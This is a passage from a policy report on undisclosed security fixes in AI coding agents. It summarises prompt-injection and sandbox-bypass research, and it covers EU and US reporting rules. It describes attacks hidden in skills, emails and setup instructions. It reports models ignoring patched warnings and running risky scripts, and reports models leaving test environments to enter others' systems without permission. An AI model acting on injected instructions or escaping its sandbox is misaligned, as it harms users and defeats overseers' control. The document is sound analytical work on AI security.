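A vendor may have run a test even if the field for it in the index is empty. The researchers did not run their own tests on the agents, and only four of the 30 vendors gave substantive comments on their entries. The index is also nearly a year old, so some vendors may have published more since.

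### What a test result applies to

Outside researchers fill some of this gap. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. Each rate applies to one model, in one harness and configuration, on one date.

Changing the harness can alter the result considerably. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two harnesses, and attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. The most effective route also changed. Across the models tested in OpenClaw, attacks worked best through a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In Nanobot, attacks on Sonnet succeeded more often through email (62.5%) than through skills (50%).

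*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested attacks hidden in a project's setup instructions. With the model and the attack held fixed, switching the harness reversed the outcome in some cases. Claude Code pauses before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on any doubts, while GitHub's Copilot CLI runs the command and then reports. Claude Code did better against one attack, but Copilot CLI did better against a variant, which the researchers attribute to Copilot CLI's security-oriented prompt. If they are right, a vendor could change such a result by editing a few sentences of a system prompt and leaving the model as it is.

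*Trojan Horse* (2026) concludes that an agent's security depends mainly on its model and that the harness only adjusts it. This may be consistent with the harness determining the outcome of particular attacks, since the model could still determine how safe an agent is on average. When the researchers tried malicious projects that had fooled one agent on another, the attacks worked between 36% and 63% of the time, depending on their goal, so a result for one agent is only a rough guide to another's security.

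Researchers often don't record enough detail to account for these differences. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 described the model too vaguely for anyone to identify it precisely, and none of the 53 discussed the problem.

Evertz and colleagues gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.63% of the time against one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% against a later one. If a study reported only that it used "GPT-3.5 Turbo", a researcher repeating the same attacks could therefore get a success rate more than three times as high. Some differences were too small to mean much, such as the one between two GPT-4o snapshots that scored 0.10% and 0.20%, or one success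 and two.

The team also repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts. The original paper identified the model only as GPT-4, but one GPT-4 snapshot caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%. These models are old, and the team did not test them as part of an agent.

Attack success rates also depend on what counts as a success. In the public competition that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. A test that did not require concealment could produce a higher success rate for the same agent.

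### How an undisclosed fix spoils a comparison

If a vendor quietly fixes a flaw and a second team then can't reproduce the attack, the original researchers may look careless even though their result was correct. The vendor could prevent this by publishing a dated note about the fix.

Researchers can also credit an improvement to the wrong change. Suppose an attack succeeds 40 times out of 100 in January. In February, the vendor tightens a permission check in the harness without announcing it, which cuts the attack's success rate to 10 in 100. The vendor then releases a new model in June. Researchers who repeat the test in July see the lower rate and conclude that the new model is safer. A company that adopts the new model but keeps the January version of the harness would then wrongly think it was protected. Other developers might copy a training method that had nothing to do with the improvement.

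The most worrying possibility is that the vendor blocked only the published attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows how much more often new attacks can succeed than old ones. It compared 40 existing test cases for an office assistant with 40 variants generated from them. Without an added defence, none of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini, but 45% of the new ones did. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate rose from 5% to 25%.

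The researchers caution that the two sets also differed in their tasks and in what counted as success, so the wording of the attacks may not explain the whole increase. They also do not say that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini on the original cases. Still, the result shows that a perfect score can mean little. If each of the 40 cases is an independent attempt, zero successes rules out a true success rate above about 7% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those 40. With a note saying that the vendor had hardened the model against that published test, researchers would know to try something new.

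### Repairs that don't hold

Some flaws return after a fix or survive it in another form. Radware found a second way to attack ChatGPT's Deep Research agent after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, and Anthropic had to repair Claude Code's deletion safeguards twice in about two months. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens, though mostly in experiments.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested an AI attacker against an AI defender on flaws in ordinary software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. After a repair had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. The agents kept working in the same sessions, so the intervals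 were not independent trials, and 18% is not an estimate of the failure rate of commercial patches. The results do show that a tester who reruns only the original exploit can wrongly declare a flaw fixed.

With agents, a repair can also work for one model and fail for another. *SkillSecurer* (2026) patched flaws in five skills and tested each with six models. Attacks worked in 13 of the 30 skill-model combinations before the patches and still worked in 3 afterward. One patch told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's agreement, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ignored this instruction and ran the risky script. Another patch put a clear prohibition in the troubleshooting section, and two models carried out the harmful step without referring to it.

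Customers therefore may not be able to tell from the version number alone whether they are safe. An advisory for this kind of flaw should also list the models the vendor tested the repair with. If the vendor says nothing, a customer may switch to a cheaper model and undo the repair without knowing it existed.

### What testing can't recover

Direct testing is still the best way to answer several questions, but others depend on information that only the vendor has.

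| Question | Can a tester answer it without the vendor's records? |
|---|---|
| Does a known attack work on the current agent? | Yes, with enough attempts |
| Which of two agents better resists the same attacks? | Yes, for those attacks and settings |
| Does the agent have flaws that the testers didn't think of? | No, though varied attacks make a surprise less likely |
| Why has a result changed since the last test? | Sometimes, if the old parts are still available to test separately |
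| Which version was the first safe one? | Sometimes, if the tester knows about the flaw and can still get the old versions |
| Was a company exposed last March, and what should it check? | Usually not |

Testers often need a record of known flaws to know what to try. Someone testing Claude Code's sandbox before the hostname repair would have found that it blocked ordinary connections to servers outside the permitted list, and might reasonably have concluded that it worked. Once researchers know about a flaw, they can look for it in other agents and check whether a repair holds.

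Past exposure is the hardest to assess. To reconstruct how an agent behaved last March, a tester would need the harness, model, system prompt and classifiers that were running then. The old program may still be available for an installed agent, although Anthropic withdrew at least one version of Claude Code. The vendor will often have replaced the hosted parts. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only that an attack could have succeeded, so the customer would still have to search the logs for signs that one did. If the logs had gaps, as Copilot's did, testing the repaired version would not reveal those gaps.

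## What regulators and public bodies are told

Customers can rarely tell by testing whether a flaw exposed them in the past. A regulator with the right powers could ask the vendor, but it would first need a reason to. The laws in force in December 2026 mostly require vendors to report attacks or serious harm, so a vendor that quietly fixes a flaw with no known victims usually doesn't have to report it.

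### How public bodies learned of the hostname flaw

Two public bodies recorded the hostname flaw in Claude Code's sandbox in May 2026, about seven weeks after Anthropic released the fix. Both relied on press coverage.

ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, published a notice on May 21, citing SecurityWeek as its source. The notice explains how the flaw worked, when it began, when Anthropic fixed it, and that it had no CVE. It advises users to install the latest version and limit the agent's access to sensitive data. The notice includes most of what an advisory from Anthropic would have contained.

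ThaiCERT's notice gives only Anthropic's answer about the first safe version, although SecurityWeek had also reported Guan's different answer. The difference doesn't matter to readers who install the latest version, but a company that had pinned version 2.1.89 might wrongly conclude that nobody disputed its safety. ThaiCERT also doesn't suggest checking what the agent did before the update or replacing credentials it could have exposed.

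The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor is less reliable. Its summary, which an AI system wrote from press articles, omits the affected versions, the repair date and any reply from Anthropic. The summary's claim that Anthropic patched the sandbox "flaws" without public disclosure or advisories is wrong for the empty-list flaw, because Anthropic had published an advisory for the library.

The monitor's compilers also classified the case as an incident rather than a hazard because the press treated the risk as real, though they acknowledged that nobody had confirmed any exploitation. Anyone using the monitor to count harm from AI agents would therefore include a case with no known victim. Both records would probably have been better if their compilers could have started from an advisory.

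### Reports of exploited flaws in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security rules for connected products, including software, comes closest to dealing with silent fixes. Its reporting rules have applied since September 11, 2026, and most of its other rules will apply from December 11, 2027.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. Manufacturers file the reports on a platform that belongs to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA and a national incident response team normally receive them at the same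 time, and the team passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available.

The public doesn't see these reports. But according to the text of the regulation on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer must tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and anything they can do to limit the harm. If the manufacturer doesn't do so in time, the response team may tell them.

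No court or regulator has applied the CRA to the hostname flaw, so how it applies is a matter of interpretation. The reporting duty would almost certainly not cover the flaw, because it requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" a flaw in someone's system without permission. Guan, a researcher, demonstrated that an attack was possible, but there is no public evidence that a malicious actor has carried one out.

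The broken sandbox was probably not a severe incident under the CRA, although a regulator might argue that it was. The CRA counts an incident as severe if it is even capable of harming a product's ability to protect sensitive data, and the hostname flaw clearly was capable of that. But an incident is normally an event, such as a break-in, and a flaw that nobody has used is probably not one. Otherwise almost every serious flaw would be reportable, and lawmakers would have had no reason to limit the other reporting trigger to exploited flaws.

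ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that a manufacturer doesn't have to report exploitation it knew about before September 11. But if Anthropic learned tomorrow that an attacker had used the hostname flaw in January, it would have 24 hours to send a warning, even though it fixed the flaw long ago. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, adds that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

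A silent fix can also make evidence of an attack less likely to appear, because customers who never hear of a flaw are less likely to look for signs that it was exploited. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that a customer's complaint can be enough to start the 24-hour reporting deadline. A vendor that says nothing about a repair may therefore never receive the evidence that would oblige it to report.

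Researchers cannot yet fill this gap through ENISA's platform. The CRA will let anyone voluntarily report a flaw, exploited or not, but ENISA says it will add this function to the platform in a later phase. For now, a researcher in Guan's position would have to contact a national response team directly.

### The later duty to publish fixed flaws

From December 2027, the CRA will deal with silent fixes much more directly. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must "share and publicly disclose information about fixed vulnerabilities". The information must include:

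- a description of the flaw, its impact and its severity
- enough detail for users to identify the affected product
- clear help with fixing the problem.

Updates must also come with messages telling users what they may need to do. This rule applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw, and whether the vendor or an outsider found it. The CVE Program only recommends disclosure in many such cases, but a manufacturer that breaks this rule could be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

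If this duty had applied in March 2026, Anthropic would probably have broken it, because a description in the library's public code would hardly have counted as clear information for Claude Code's users.

The empty-list flaw is harder to judge because it had a CVE and an advisory for the library, so Anthropic could say that it had published a description and a severity score. But the entry did not name Claude Code, so it is unclear whether it helped users learn that the product was affected. The CRA makes manufacturers responsible for handling flaws in their products' components, which suggests that Anthropic could not have relied on its argument that the root cause was in the library.

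Manufacturers may delay publication "in duly justified cases" if they think publishing would create more risk than benefit, but only until users have had the chance to apply the patch. This broadly matches the evidence in favour of a short delay. It rules out permanent silence but leaves some room for argument about when the delay must end. A company that pins its agent to one version for six months could arguably have applied the patch on the first day, so a vendor probably couldn't wait for every such customer to update. With the hostname flaw, Anthropic would have struggled to justify any delay after the release, since anyone could already read about the bypass in the public code.

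The CRA also requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. That could help customers who pin versions because they fear new features will break their work. For Claude Code, it might mean a patched older version without the dozens of other changes in a typical release. "Technically feasible" leaves vendors some freedom, and fast-moving projects would have to maintain several versions at once.

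#### Agents already on the market

A product that was on the EU market before December 11, 2027 has to meet the new rules only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. The duty to report exploited flaws applies whether or not the product is modified. Claude Code and Codex are already available, so their vendors could argue that the duty to publish fixed flaws doesn't cover these tools at first.

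This argument might not hold for long. Addleshaw Goddard says ordinary updates usually don't count as substantial modifications, but one might if it materially changes how data flows or adds a new way for outsiders to reach the product. Agents often gain features that do this. For example, a connection to a new outside service could qualify if the vendor's original risk assessment had not foreseen it.

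Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's account of the guidance, says that even a substantial modification to an older product doesn't oblige the manufacturer to make the entire product comply. A vendor could therefore add a new feature in 2028 and claim that a flaw in its old sandbox was still exempt. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this, especially if the new feature relied on the sandbox. The Commission's guidance is also not legally binding.

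### Installed programs, hosted agents and open source

The CRA applies to software that customers download and run, but generally not to software they only access remotely. Claude Code is therefore a product under the CRA, while an agent available only as a website usually isn't.

Much of Claude Code runs on remote servers, which the CRA can also cover. The CRA treats remote data processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the processing, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Claude Code can't do its main job without a model, so Anthropic's model service probably qualifies. A classifier on Anthropic's servers that reviews the agent's actions may also qualify, since automatic review would not work without it. The answer is less clear when customers get the model through another company's cloud, because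 Anthropic may have designed the model without being responsible for the service.

The publication duty applies less clearly to repairs made on a server. It begins once "a security update has been made available", which fits a program that customers install better than a classifier that changes without any action by them. A vendor might argue that a server repair is not such an update. But the CRA treats the remote part as part of the product and requires manufacturers to handle the product's vulnerabilities, so it seems more sensible to read the duty as covering server repairs.

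The earlier cases of hosted agents are hard to classify for the same reason. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent would probably be outside the CRA if people could use it only through a browser, but ChatGPT also comes as a downloadable app, and the servers that support the app may count as part of that product. Microsoft 365 Copilot raises a similar question because people can use it inside installed Office programs. If the CRA did cover Copilot, Microsoft's reason for not disclosing the audit log flaw, that customers had nothing to install, would be much weaker.

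An open-source agent is not automatically exempt from the CRA. Orrick explains that free open-source software normally doesn't count as being on the market under the CRA, but may if its developer uses it to make money from other products or services. Codex is open source, but it is probably covered because OpenAI sells access to the models behind it. A volunteer project with no such business might not be covered. An organisation that supports open-source projects without being their manufacturer can have lighter duties as a "steward". Stewards are not subject to fines, and their reporting duties begin in December 2027.

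A company that builds its own agent on Anthropic's code also has duties. Under the July guidance, it must report an exploited flaw in a shared component only if attackers have exploited the flaw in the company's own product. Otherwise, it must still deal with the flaw, and it must tell the component's maintainer unless it can confirm that the maintainer already knows.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

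The EU's AI Act deals with AI more broadly but is a poorer fit for silent fixes to agents. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to providers of these models "and not AI systems", but a coding agent's sandbox is part of the system around a model.

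The chapter does say that developers should consider the software into which they may integrate a model, because it can affect how well their safeguards work. Before releasing the model, they must send the Commission's AI Office a report on it and its risks, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model's abilities or the tools it can use have changed materially.

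If Anthropic had told the AI Office that Claude Code's sandbox kept a serious risk at an acceptable level, discovering the hostname flaw should have prompted an update, because the flaw meant the sandbox didn't work. But customers can leave the sandbox off, so Anthropic probably didn't rely on it in that way. An ordinary repair to the harness probably doesn't trigger an update, but a change to the model's weights or main safeguards is more likely to.

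Serious incidents have a separate procedure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting them, depending on severity. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, covering the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the repairs. Such reports would be very useful for understanding an agent's safety, but the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm, such as death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The hostname flaw is not known to have caused any harm.

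The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. The code asks developers to publish summaries of their model reports when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but these summaries would be unlikely to list a repaired permission check.

One of the code's recitals warns that information about the causes of an incident may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident, so it advises developers to keep records before anything goes wrong. A vendor that followed this advice would have a record of its quiet repairs to give the AI Office if one later proved relevant.

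The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can request information, ask for access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions with the developer and uses these powers when those discussions aren't enough. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

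### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
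- a catastrophic risk, such as a very large cyberattack, causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The hostname flaw fits none of these, since there is no evidence that it hurt anyone or that a model used it to deceive Anthropic. An attack through such a flaw would usually not qualify either. If someone had used it to steal a company's source code, the company could have suffered a large loss without SB 53 requiring a report.

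The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will anonymise and combine the reports, so customers couldn't use the summary to tell whether their own agent was affected. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one, but a repair to a sandbox is unlikely to count as either.

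New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it imposes no reporting duty yet. As amended, it largely follows California's approach but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The hostname flaw would probably fall outside this law for the same reasons.

The table gives the position in December 2026. The last column is an interpretation in every row.

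| Rule and status | What triggers it | Who is told, and when | Does the public see it? | Would it cover the hostname flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA reports, in force since September 11, 2026 | An exploited flaw or a severe incident | A national response team and ENISA, within 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | No, but affected users must hear of it | No, without evidence of an attack |
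| CRA publication, from December 11, 2027 | A security update that repairs a flaw | The public, once the update is available, with a limited delay in justified cases | Yes | Yes for a new product, uncertain for one already on sale |
| EU code, model reports, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | A new model, or a material change to the case for its safety | The AI Office, before release or when the case changes | At most a summary | Probably not |
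| EU code, serious incidents, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Serious harm involving a model | The AI Office, and national authorities where relevant, within two to 15 days | No | No |
| SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days | Only in an anonymised annual summary | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A safety incident, much as in California | A New York state office, within 72 hours | The report is for the state, not customers | Probably not |

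### What regulators asked for in 2026

Regulators can seek unpublished records from companies, in addition to the reports that vendors must send them. In 2026, for example, the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both sought information from Anthropic and OpenAI about wider safety incidents, though not about silent patching.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The European Commission's AI Office then asked both companies for more information in October, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (*两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026). On December 6, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was studying their answers and could open formal investigations that month (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

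The Commission may have less authority here than its list of powers suggests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. A similar dispute could arise over a flaw in a harness, since a company might argue that the Commission's powers apply to its model, not the harness.

In the United States, the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Such a broad request could turn up records of repaired flaws, though nothing suggests that the FTC was looking for them.

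The European case also shows a limit on this kind of power. The AI Office knew what to ask about because the companies had already described the incidents in public, but when a flaw is fixed silently, a regulator has no known incident to ask about. It could ask a vendor for a list of every security flaw repaired in the past year, but it would need a reason for such a broad request and enough staff to read the answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

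### Confidential reports and public notices

Confidential reporting has advantages while a flaw is still unfixed. A vendor can warn the authorities of an attack before it has a fix, without telling other attackers where to look. Response teams in several countries can then watch for the same attack. Vendors may also be more candid in private, and lawmakers have tried to encourage candor. Under the CRA, reporting alone doesn't increase a company's liability, and the EU code says reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

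Authorities can also withhold the most sensitive reports from each other. In exceptional circumstances, a national team may delay passing a report to other countries. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when sharing would create an imminent high risk, even ENISA initially receives only general information. This caution is sensible, since cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the new register both a powerful defensive tool and an "extraordinary target".

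After the repair, the case for confidentiality weakens, because a confidential report gives customers none of the information that an advisory would. Even if a regulator had received a full account of the hostname flaw on March 31, it could not have updated the laptops of companies on the slower release channel or known which of those companies' credentials the agent could reach.

A regulator could pass the warning on, but the CRA doesn't make this automatic. A response team may inform users if the manufacturer fails to tell them about an exploited flaw, and may make an incident public if that is in the public interest. ENISA adds repaired flaws from the reports to the European vulnerability database only if they are already publicly known and the manufacturer agrees. A flaw can therefore go through the whole reporting system without getting a public entry.

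Confidential records would be more useful for judging a vendor than for protecting its customers. From December 2027, manufacturers covered by the CRA must document the vulnerabilities they become aware of, and national authorities can demand the records they need to check compliance. An authority could compare these records with a vendor's public notices to calculate the share of repaired flaws that the vendor had published, which outsiders can't do. The authority could publish that share without revealing any of the flaws, but the CRA does not require it to.
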